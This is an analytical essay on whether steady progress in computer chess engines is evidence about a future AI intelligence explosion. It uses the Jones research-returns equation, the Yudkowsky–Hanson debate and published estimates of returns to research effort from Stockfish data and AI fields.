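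## Why can progress without a feedback loop not show what a loop would do?

Stronger chess engines did little to increase the effort people put into building the next ones. A sceptic about fast takeoff could accept this and still think that decades of steady progress are some evidence against it. Whether they are depends on how research effort turns into progress, which economists describe with an equation.

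### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a model of how new ideas drive economic growth. In Epoch AI's notation it is

(1/A) dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is efficiency, or how much a program achieves with a given amount of computation, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate. If the left side equals 0.4, A is growing at a continuous rate of 40% a year and doubles about every 1.7 years.

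E is research effort, the labour and other resources people put into improving the program in a given period. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps at any moment. If λ is 1, twice the effort makes A grow twice as fast. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they help one another.

The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort can produce. Ideas get harder to find because each can be discovered only once and people tend to find the easy ones first. In chess programming, pruning was one of the easy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an example from AI, the early gain developers made by removing duplicated text from their training data. The remaining symbol, θ (theta), is a constant for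 the general productivity of research, which affects how fast A grows but not whether growth speeds up or slows down.

The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. A sustained 1% rise in effort eventually raises A by about 0.5% if r is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if r is 1.5.

A straight line on an Elo graph corresponds roughly to exponential growth in A. Each doubling of computing power has raised chess ratings by a nearly constant amount, and doubling a program's efficiency helps about as much as doubling the computer's speed. So if ratings rise by the same number of points each year, efficiency is growing by about the same percentage each year.

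Suppose that effort grows at a constant rate n for reasons unconnected with the program, for instance because more people take up engine programming and testing gets cheaper. Let g be the growth rate of A, the left side of the equation. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating gives

(1/g) dg/dt = λn − βg

The first term on the right is the push from rising effort, and the second is the drag from ideas getting harder to find. While g is small, the push is larger and g rises. If g is large, the drag is larger and g falls. It settles where the two are equal:

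g = λn/β = rn

A therefore eventually grows exponentially, at r times the growth rate of effort, for any positive r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an integrated form of the equation, in which A^β rises with the total research done so far, adjusted for duplication. This gives the same result, because that total grows exponentially if effort does.

Now let the system do the research itself. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, or E = kA, where k depends on the computing power available to run the system. Epoch AI holds this computing power constant. Substituting kA for E gives

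(1/A) dA/dt = θk^λ · A^(λ−β)

If r is below 1, λ is smaller than β, so the exponent is negative and the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is 1, A drops out of the right side and growth stays exponential. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same three regimes in a more general model. When A rises by 1%, the percentage change in the speed of improvement, dA/dt, is the sum of two contributions. The first is the direct effect of past progress on the search for new ideas, which is 1 − β in the Jones equation. The second comes from the feedback loop and is the percentage gain in capability from 1% more efficiency, multiplied by the percentage gain in the speed of improvement from 1% more capability. In the simple case above, that product is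 λ. If the two contributions add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs. In computer chess the second contribution was close to zero, because programs that played better chess did not do research. The chess record can therefore provide evidence about the first contribution at most.

### Three worlds with the same past

Three hypothetical worlds illustrate the problem. In each, β is 1 and A has long been growing at a continuous rate of 0.4 a year. The worlds differ only in r, which is 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and in how fast outside effort has been growing. Then, in all three, the system takes over the research. At that moment it supplies exactly as much effort as people had been supplying, and from then on effort rises and falls with A.

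| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of outside effort before the switch | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Doubling time of A before the switch | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| First doubling after the switch | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Second doubling | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 years |
| Third doubling | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |
| A four years after the switch (1 at the switch) | 3.2 | 5.0 | 25 |

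Before the switch, the three curves for A are identical, so no one could tell from them which world they were in. After the switch, each doubling in the first world takes about 41% longer than the one before, while each doubling in the third world takes about 29% less time. The doubling times in the third world add up to five years, so A diverges five years after the switch.

The date also follows from a formula in Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. If g is the growth rate at the switch, then

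time to divergence = 1 / (β(r − 1)g) = 1 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 5 years

Efficiency will not become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by the point where it diverges. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960 three researchers fitted a diverging curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population remains finite, but such a model can still describe the years before its divergence well.

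The third world also depends on generous parameter values. With β at 1, λ equals r, so doubling the effort more than doubles the growth rate. Setting β to 0.5 and λ to 0.75 gives the same r without that assumption. The past still looks the same, but the divergence comes ten years after the switch instead of five.

The first world slows down partly because outside inputs stop growing at the switch. Cunningham and colleagues hold such inputs fixed in their definition of self-sustaining acceleration to isolate the effect of the loop. In practice, people might keep adding computers. If computing power grew by 0.8 a year in the first world, and research effort were proportional to computing power times A, the growth rate of A would double from 0.4 to 0.8 and stay there, even though r is only 0.5. An r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway driven by software alone, but automating research could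 still speed up progress.

Even once a loop is running, identifying it takes time. One year after the switch, A has grown by 44%, 49% and 56% in the three worlds, and noisy measurements could easily hide those differences. Li and colleagues calculate how many new ideas an observer must see to tell a constant rate of discovery from a rising one. If each idea raises A by 1% and the observer accepts a 5% risk of error, their formula gives about 110 ideas for telling the third world from the second. By then A has nearly tripled, and more than two of the five years before divergence have passed. The formula also assumes that the observer sees every idea as it arrives and knows the earlier rate of discovery, which no real observer could expect.

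### What a smooth curve is evidence for

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two hypotheses:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the first is true) / P(evidence if the second is true)

A feedback loop would run away if r were 1.5 and fizzle out if r were 0.5. The long, smooth curve of chess progress dates from a time when all the effort came from outside the programs, so it is equally likely under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the curve is not evidence for or against a runaway. A forecaster who gave a runaway a 20% chance before seeing the curve should still give it 20% afterwards.

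For chess the fraction is only approximately 1, because chess progress did have weak feedback loops through sales, publicity and, since 2020, training data. If these loops had been strong enough to change its pace, we could learn something about them from the curve. The previous sections give little reason to think they were.

The argument also depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody has measured r separately. The curve for A is the same in all three worlds, but in the ten years before the switch, effort grew about 3,000-fold in the first, 55-fold in the second and 14-fold in the third. Anyone with reliable figures for effort could therefore calculate r by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI has tried to do this with Stockfish's testing data, and the next section examines the result. Such an estimate relies on the record of effort, which people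 who cite the smoothness of chess progress usually leave out.

The second assumption is that the smoothness of one technology is no evidence about technology in general. Suppose someone suspects that technologies share some resistance to sudden change, and gives a smooth chess record a 90% chance if they do and a 60% chance if they don't. The fraction is then 1.5, and a belief held at 50% should rise to 60%. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound, and it makes chess modest evidence, as one case among many. This argument differs from the claim that chess engines became superhuman without taking off and other AI will do the same. It needs a broad sample of technologies and an explanation of why the resistance would still hold once a technology does its own research.

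### Moore's law with the researchers on the chips

Yudkowsky reached the same objection through the Lucas critique, a problem in economics. In the 1970s many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. It seemed to let governments reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that the data came from a period when the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank stopped doing so to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation and changed their behaviour, which shifted the curve. To predict the effects of a new policy, economists needed a model of the behaviour that had produced the curve.

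Yudkowsky applies this to graphs of technological progress, all of which come from a period when human brains did the research. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why his chart of Moore's law continued at the same slope past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since engineers produce the trend.

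Yudkowsky imagines human researchers who double the speed of computers every 18 months and then become programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of work in 9 calendar months, and the 18 after that in 4.5. These times add up to 36 months, at which point computer speed is infinite. (If the researchers move to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, it takes 26 months.) He didn't believe these figures as a forecast, but he thought the real curve would still bend sharply upwards.

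The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In the debate, Yudkowsky compared two readings of Moore's law, in which computer speed grows exponentially either with calendar time or with the time that researchers spend thinking and experimenting. Human researchers think at a constant speed, so both readings fit the past equally well. Their predictions differ only when the researchers speed up.

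Yudkowsky also proposed telling a strong loop from a weak one by suddenly changing the output and seeing how the rate of progress changes. If Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to build them, he guessed that the next doubling might have taken 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers had been running on the chips, a jump of six doublings would have made them 64 times as fast. In the same test for chess, a sealed engine rated 300 points above their own would have given the Stockfish developers of 2015 a better sparring partner, but each patch would have taken them about as long as before.

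The weakness of the 18, 9, 4.5 sequence is its assumption that a fixed amount of thinking always produces the next doubling, which means setting β to zero in the Jones equation. Yudkowsky defended the conclusion by arguing that if chips got harder to improve fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved exponential progress. That would be right if the number of engineers had stayed the same. In the r = 0.5 world, people achieve perfectly exponential progress because effort keeps growing, and the loop still fizzles. According to Cunningham and colleagues, semiconductors are one of the industries in which steady progress has required ever more research effort.

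Elsewhere in the same paper, Yudkowsky writes that Intel's spending on research and factories had grown exponentially, but more slowly than computing power. His argument needs this fact because the Moore's law curve alone is compatible with any r. If that spending is a fair measure of effort, r was above 1 and the loop would accelerate. But this support is uncertain, since much of the money went into factories, and faster thinking would not speed up factory construction by the same factor.

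### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far" that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions. He argued that a theorist who explains the empty regions of the distant universe by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter close to home. Similarly, theorists should show that concepts like Yudkowsky's "recursion" work on familiar growth processes before using them to forecast an unfamiliar one. Yudkowsky asked how, under that rule, anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence from concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict them well.

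Hanson gave the example of a start-up that analyses many models of demand for its product and finds that sales either stay tiny or explode. The start-up then argues that even a 0.1% chance of the explosion justifies the investment. But very few million-dollar investments have ever earned billions, however many models allow it. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson concluded that finding models with an explosion is little evidence of whether one will happen. His later *Foom Debate, Again* added a rough base rate. Over the last few million years, dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone, but overall growth rates have made a large and lasting jump only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, so Hanson wanted a specific reason to expect a fourth jump from it.

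This is a fair warning against confident forecasts of an explosion. The Jones equation allows growth to fizzle out as readily as it allows runaway growth, and anyone arguing for fast takeoff has to explain why r should be above 1. Hanson was also right that loops need not accelerate. His example was cheaper transport, which lets an economy specialise more, which in turn improves transport.

Hanson's advice to use tested concepts does not justify the inference from chess, however. He recommends the economics of growth as a source of such concepts, and the Jones equation, which comes from that field, already implies that a record of progress without a feedback loop cannot show what a loop would do. His rule also requires a nearby case that shares the relevant cause. By that rule, the way to learn how loops behave is to study familiar processes that have them, such as the growth of cities or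 of the transport networks in his own example. Computer chess is familiar and well measured, but its progress involved almost no feedback loop.

Hanson's preference for past cases is a version of what psychologists call the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture every errand. Yudkowsky accepts this method for cases that closely resemble earlier ones. He expects it to do worse when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, and he sees it as a warning sign when everyone picks a different set of old cases. The chess comparison seems to have this problem, because people who cite it must decide that the domain matters more than where the research comes from.

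Hanson also complained that Yudkowsky never said what separates a "tremendous" effect of one improvement on the next from a "fractional" one. In the Jones equation, the dividing line is r = 1 when outside inputs are held fixed.

### How long one trip round the loop takes

In the equation, a gain in A immediately increases research effort. Real systems need time to design, build and train a successor before it can start work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether divergence is possible.

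A process made of separate rounds can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date, since each round adds a finite amount. If every round takes at least a month, at most 60 fit into five years, so A is still finite at the end, however much each round adds. The generation time therefore has to approach zero, and fast enough that the total time stays finite. Rounds lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on get shorter without limit, but their total also grows without limit, so A doesn't diverge at any finite date. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, so A diverges after two years if the gains from successive rounds add up without limit, even if each gain is smaller than the last.

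Yudkowsky's Moore's law example has the second pattern, with rounds of 18, 9 and 4.5 months. If a new generation of chips always took at least six months to build, the rounds would instead last 18, 9, 6, 6 and 6 months, and so on. Computer speed would settle into doubling every six months, three times as often as at the start, rather than becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this as a likely course for AI. Growth would speed up until the generation time reached its minimum, continue exponentially at the new rate, and level off as the technology neared its limits.

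Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. In their model, any delay prevents divergence. Growth can still be very fast, because when r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in every delay period. If r is 1.5 and the delay is six months, a system that is a million times as efficient as it was at the start would be about a billion times as efficient six months later.

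Progress in the r = 1.5 world therefore no longer becomes infinite at year five, but it may keep much of its earlier acceleration. Takeoff can be fast without progress ever becoming infinite. Ord points out that if AI made research run ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited period cannot establish whether a process will diverge, because that depends on how the returns and the generation time change afterwards. Measurements from inside a working loop would still be some evidence, but computer chess can't supply them for the main loop in question, because chess engines never took over designing their successors.

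## Can chess data show how strong a feedback loop would be?

The strength of any feedback loop depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chess data could help show this even without a loop, because people have to find improvements to chess engines too. If chess research has run into steep diminishing returns, and AI research resembles it, then progress would also slow when AI systems do the AI research. This is a better argument for sceptics than the claim that engines passed human level without taking off, but it requires a way to measure the returns and a reason to think that they carry over to AI.

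### Exponential inputs, linear ratings

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten made an influential version of the argument on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University. He showed a graph on which chess engines' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithm performance had grown exponentially. He asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a designer's intelligence brought only linear growth in how well it designed machines.

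Felten gave the answer in one sentence, but the steps are easy to fill in. Let I be the intelligence of the machines and t the time. If design performance rises by a fixed amount each time I doubles, it is proportional to the logarithm of I. The speed at which I rises is then also proportional to log I:

dI/dt = c log I

Dividing by log I and integrating up to time T gives

∫ dI / log I = cT

For large I, the integral is roughly I / log I, because log I changes so slowly that it behaves almost like a constant. So I is roughly cT log I. Taking logarithms of that expression shows that log I is roughly log T, since the other terms grow much more slowly. Therefore

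I ≈ cT log T

Felten called this barely more than linear growth. When time T increases from 100 to 1,000 units, T log T grows 15-fold, compared with 10-fold for linear growth. Machines would keep improving, but their percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

Felten found it plausible that machine design works like this, based on his knowledge of computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require, but he did not claim to know it. He thought that people who predict an explosion should have to explain why machine design is different. This is a fair reply to Good's "unquestionably".

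### The choice of scale

The step from the rating graph to the equation is a problem because the equation uses Elo points as the unit of design performance. Several readers objected that a linear rise in Elo could just as well count as an exponential rise in quality. Felten responded in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* by describing an alternative scale, ExpElo, which exponentiates each player's Elo rating. ExpElo predicts the same results as Elo, but uses the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. On an ExpElo graph, the straight line of chess progress becomes an exponential curve.

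The meaning we choose for "better at design" determines the forecast. The following results all use Thompson and colleagues' average of 73 points per doubling of computing power in Felten's argument and vary only that meaning.

| Assumption about design performance | Speed of improvement | Intelligence at a late time T |
|---|---|---|
| 73 Elo points add a fixed amount | proportional to log I | about T log T |
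| 120 points double it | proportional to I^0.6 | about T^2.5 |
| 73 points double it | proportional to I | exponential |
| 36.5 points double it | proportional to I² | infinite at a finite date |

The first row is Felten's. The second assumes that design performance doubles with every 120 Elo points, as the odds of winning a game do. All four rows are compatible with every game ever played, so chess results cannot show which row is right.

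Felten defended Elo as the natural scale because Arpad Elo proposed it long before anyone used it in arguments about AI, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we can only rank players from worse to better, so any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably right for chess, but thought that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong. Another reader pointed out that such measures also have limits, and that progress on them slows once only the hard cases remain.

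Liedes made the stronger argument in this exchange. Classes 200 points wide are convenient for sorting human players, but they don't show how much faster a research project would go if its researchers became 200 points better at research. A feedback loop depends on how soon the next improvement arrives, which neither Elo nor ExpElo measures.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the performance of AI systems has grown much more slowly than the hardware behind them. He cites the study by Thompson and colleagues, which includes chess as an example. This argument has the same problem with units as Felten's. Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find, and this argument doesn't depend on a rating scale. In the Jones equation, it is the claim that β is above zero, and the question is how large β is.

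### Did the ratings level off?

Felten also predicted in his reply that ratings would soon stop rising on either scale because engines were approaching perfect play. He imagined a player who makes one wrong move every two games. Against a perfect opponent, this player would draw the half of its games that it plays without error and, at worst, lose the rest. It would score at least 25%, so its rating would be no more than about 200 Elo points below perfection. Felten used Ken Regan's research on engine error rates to estimate a perfect player's rating at around 3,600. He thought AlphaZero might be at 3,500, and ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so only a couple of years of growth seemed to be left.

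The ratings did not level off on that schedule. In 2020, about when growth should have ended, Stockfish made an unusually large jump with its new neural network. It kept improving later, though more slowly. Between June 2023 and September 2026, it gained 94 points in Stefan Pohl's test matches, or about 29 points a year, compared with the old average of about 50.

These later gains don't prove that the ceiling of 3,600 was wrong, because each list has its own opponents, time limits and starting point. Adding Pohl's 94 points to the 3,502 that led the Swedish list at the end of 2018 would not give a number comparable with Regan's estimate. A ceiling must exist, since no player can do better than perfect play, and the growing share of draws suggests that engines are getting closer to it. This makes chess data hard to use as evidence about diminishing returns, because a slowdown near perfect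 play could come from the rules of chess and have no counterpart in AI research.

### An estimate from Stockfish

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, avoided the dispute between Elo and ExpElo by measuring efficiency, the A of the Jones equation. If a new version of Stockfish plays as well as the old one with half the computation, its efficiency has doubled, regardless of the scale used for playing strength. With records of A and research effort, they could estimate r, the returns to research effort.

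The record of efficiency starts from the Elo gains of successive versions of Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in computation with a formula based on the Stockfish project's measurements of how many points extra speed is worth:

new efficiency / old efficiency = exp(Elo gain / 143)

A gain of 99 points therefore counts as a doubling of efficiency, and a gain of 329 points as a tenfold increase. This gave 255 usable data points.

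They measured effort by counting the tests that Fishtest completed each day, as a major Stockfish contributor had recommended. This measure is detailed and closely connected to the work.

The last step was to find the values of λ and β that best connect the two records. Over the time between two versions, the Jones equation implies

(later A)^β − (earlier A)^β = βθ × (total of E^λ over that time)

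Progress never follows such a formula exactly, so the model includes random variation, and it allows for occasional large jumps because the neural network of 2020 had caused one. Erdil and colleagues then used maximum likelihood, a method that selects the parameter values under which the observed record would have been most probable. They obtained

r = λ/β = 0.392 / 0.476 ≈ 0.82

The paper reports 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 found by refitting the model 100 times. Epoch AI, where all three researchers worked, rounds the estimate to 0.83.

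According to these values, doubling the number of tests makes efficiency grow about 31% faster, while each doubling of efficiency already achieved reduces the growth from the same number of tests by about 28%. In a feedback loop, each doubling of efficiency would also double the number of tests, so the two effects would almost cancel and growth would slow by only about 6% per doubling. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in efficiency, would take about 13 years rather than the 10 it would take at a constant rate.

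Under Felten's equation, each doubling of intelligence cuts the percentage growth rate nearly in half. Stockfish's development records, also from chess, suggest instead that the loop would slow so gradually that it would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

The estimate also doesn't establish that r is below 1. Its standard error of 0.15 gives a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 1.12. If the errors are normally distributed, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true value is above 1, even if the rest of the model is right. Epoch AI concluded that the result is "some weak evidence against 'foom'" (a nickname for a runaway) if AI research is anything like research on chess engines.

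A simpler calculation divides the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency by the growth rate of the number of tests. Over the same period, these were 55% and 23% a year, which gives r = 2.4, well above 1. This shortcut works if growth has already settled at r times the growth of effort, as in the three worlds of the previous section, but Stockfish's growth probably hadn't. If r is 0.83, effort that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run, so most of the observed 55% would be a temporary burst. Fishtest began in 2013 and may have opened up many easy improvements. Erdil and colleagues have good reason to prefer their own estimate, but it warrants some caution because a common alternative method nearly triples it.

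### How far to trust it

The conversion from Elo to computation matters more than the standard error suggests. Counting 20% more doublings of efficiency in the same rating gains lowers β proportionally and raises r by 20%. r would reach exactly 1 if a doubling were worth 82 Elo points instead of 99.

Hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 gives an idea of how uncertain the conversion from rating points to doublings of computation is. The software gains between the two versions were worth five doublings. The rating gap was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own matches and 379 on the independent list, which works out to 126 and 76 points per doubling. Replacing 99 with these values gives an r of about 0.65 and 1.1, on opposite sides of 1. Neither is a proper correction, because the conversion has to match the conditions under which the ratings were measured. The published standard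 error treats the conversion as fixed, so it leaves out this source of error.

Progress may also affect effort, which makes λ harder to estimate. When a new approach looks promising, as neural networks did in 2020, developers have more ideas to try and volunteers may be more willing to lend their computers. The number of tests then rises because progress is easy, which makes λ look larger than it is. Developers may also run more tests when good ideas are scarce, hoping to find tiny gains, and this makes λ look smaller than it is. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an instrument, something that changes effort but has no other connection to progress, such as a company donating servers to Fishtest for reasons unrelated to chess. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but did not find one that was both plausible and backed by enough data.

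Even without this complication, the evidence that tests matter is limited. Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The data were about 16 times as probable under the model in which tests affect progress as under one in which they don't. A separate statistical test gave a p-value of 0.004. These results are respectable, but Erdil and colleagues warn that extra controls or a different model could overturn them.

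It's also unclear what a Fishtest test measures. Each one combines a programmer's idea with tens of thousands of games on volunteers' computers. If AI systems took over the programming and the number of computers stayed the same, there would be many more ideas but not many more games. Research effort as the estimate measures it would hardly rise, contrary to the assumption that it grows in proportion to efficiency. Tests also leave out work that reached Stockfish from elsewhere, such as the Leela project's training data. Erdil and colleagues use chess to show how hard it is to decide what counts as research effort, since one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or every researcher who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth in effort means a lower r.

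The largest gap is between chess and research. In a feedback loop, A would have to measure how much research a given amount of computing power can do, but Stockfish's A measures only how well the program plays chess, so the estimate applies to AI only by analogy. It shows how fast one group of programmers used up the good ideas for one kind of program, which had been developed for decades and was already close to the limit of how well chess can be played.

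### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues made rougher estimates for four other fields. Two are the AI fields of computer vision, where programs interpret images, and reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. The other two are SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true, and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to deliver goods from several warehouses.

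| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but each estimate is based on only one figure for efficiency growth and a count of people who had published on the subject. Erdil and colleagues started with a deliberately wide range of possible values, in which r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 38, and used Bayes' rule to narrow it. With one data point per field, they could not check whether the Jones equation fits.

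According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, none of the four results is statistically significant, but the paper's own interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The SAT figure is shaky, though, because its two-year doubling time comes from the usual doubling time for hardware and a statement in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

The vision and reinforcement-learning figures measure how much computation or data a system needs for training, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation each one uses once trained. So for these figures, r = 1 is not the exact boundary between a feedback loop that accelerates and one that fizzles out.

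Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the productivity of the whole US economy and got about 0.25. That estimate used 66 years of data but was less informative than the one for Stockfish, because research and productivity had risen so closely together that the data could barely separate λ from β. Stockfish's tests and gains moved more independently of each other, so chess gives the best statistical estimate of the group.

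Chess has the best data and an r slightly below 1, while the fields closer to modern AI have poor data and values above 1. Epoch AI gave more weight to chess because its data are better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gave more weight to image recognition because it is closer to the systems that would do AI research. Relevance should probably count for more than data quality here, but that leaves a wide range of possible values for r.

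### What later work made of the number

Forethought lists the chess estimate of r as 0.8, alongside the other fields and a very rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general. It then raises its overall estimate for two reasons. First, the efficiency data mostly miss the improvements companies make to AI systems after the main training run, such as giving them tools and better instructions. Second, new systems can do things that older ones couldn't do at any price. Forethought guesses that each of these could double r, and ends up with a range of about 1 to 4. It lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of computer chips stops growing, since researchers would then have less room for experiments.

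These adjustments are guesses, and they are larger than the gap between the chess estimate and the threshold of 1. Forethought also shows that progress can be fast below the threshold. In its example with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer, yet AI software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. So someone who accepted the chess estimate unadjusted could still expect very fast progress in the year after AI took over the research.

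Newer estimates use data from AI itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on work by Ho and Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90% interval lies entirely above 1 in only one of the three. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

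That calculation averages the three fields and uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 31% (a factor of 2^0.39). A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. The Stockfish data gave a λ of 0.39, and economists usually expect a value below 1. If we keep the same r but set λ to 1, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 21%. Progress would still accelerate, but it would take longer to become ten times as fast.

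Chan and colleagues give several reasons why r could be higher or lower than these estimates. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, and some software improvements help only on large computers. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger savings at high levels of computing power than at low ones. If the growth in computing power caused part of the measured software gains, r would be lower in a world where that growth stopped. But r could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. It could also be higher because many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional researcher, in which case gains in ability matter more than the model assumes.

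The most recent estimate comes from Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). It separates efficiency, the cost of running AI on tasks it can already do, from capability, the range of research tasks it can do at all. A runaway requires both to improve fast enough. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against treating that share as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

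Chess has the lowest central value among the published estimates Tadepalli compares. For his own efficiency estimate, he divides the rate at which AI systems became more efficient at fixed tasks (0.92 a year) by the rate at which AI companies' research staff grew (0.86 a year), which gives r = 1.07. The same shortcut gave 2.4 for Stockfish, when the fuller method gave 0.83. It assumes that growth has settled into a steady pattern, which is doubtful for an industry whose staff has been more than doubling every year since late 2022. A similar error would change the 1.07 figure substantially, and nobody can say in which direction without more detailed data.

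### Computing power for experiments

In all these estimates, adding researchers is enough to increase research effort. But AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and in a software-only loop the number of chips stays fixed. A million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu work out when a software-only explosion is possible. In the notation of the Jones equation, their conditions are:

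- If σ is above 1, researchers can largely replace experiments, and the condition is the familiar one, r > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of research counts, and the condition becomes r × (labour's share) > 1.
- If σ is below 1, fixed computing power puts an upper limit on research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion is then possible only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as A rises.

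The last condition is so demanding that, if it held, a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. The middle condition is demanding too. A summary of Ho and Whitfill's essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a calculation in which computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input. That leaves one third for labour, so r would have to be above 3. Among the estimates based on AI, only the tops of the ranges are that high, and the chess estimate is far lower.

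An upper limit on research effort can still be high. Suppose effort depends equally on computing power K and labour L:

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ at 0.83, ρ is −0.2. If K and L both start at 1, effort also starts at 1. As L grows without limit while K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and effort approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. The blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about the same figure, with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers speeding up software progress 30-fold. Such a limit would rule out a mathematical explosion but would still allow decades of progress in a year while that pace lasted.

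The limit is very sensitive to σ. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses a value of 0.61 for how easily one kind of task can replace another. If the same value applied to experiments, the formula would give a limit of about 3. The post quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of this parameter. The formula also assumes labour and computing power are in balance today. If companies have far more computing power than their researchers can use well, extra researchers would help much more at first.

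Forethought describes several ways around the limit. Researchers can try ideas on small systems and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better researchers would also choose their experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them and stop a run once the answer is clear. More efficient training reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so the same chips can run more of them.

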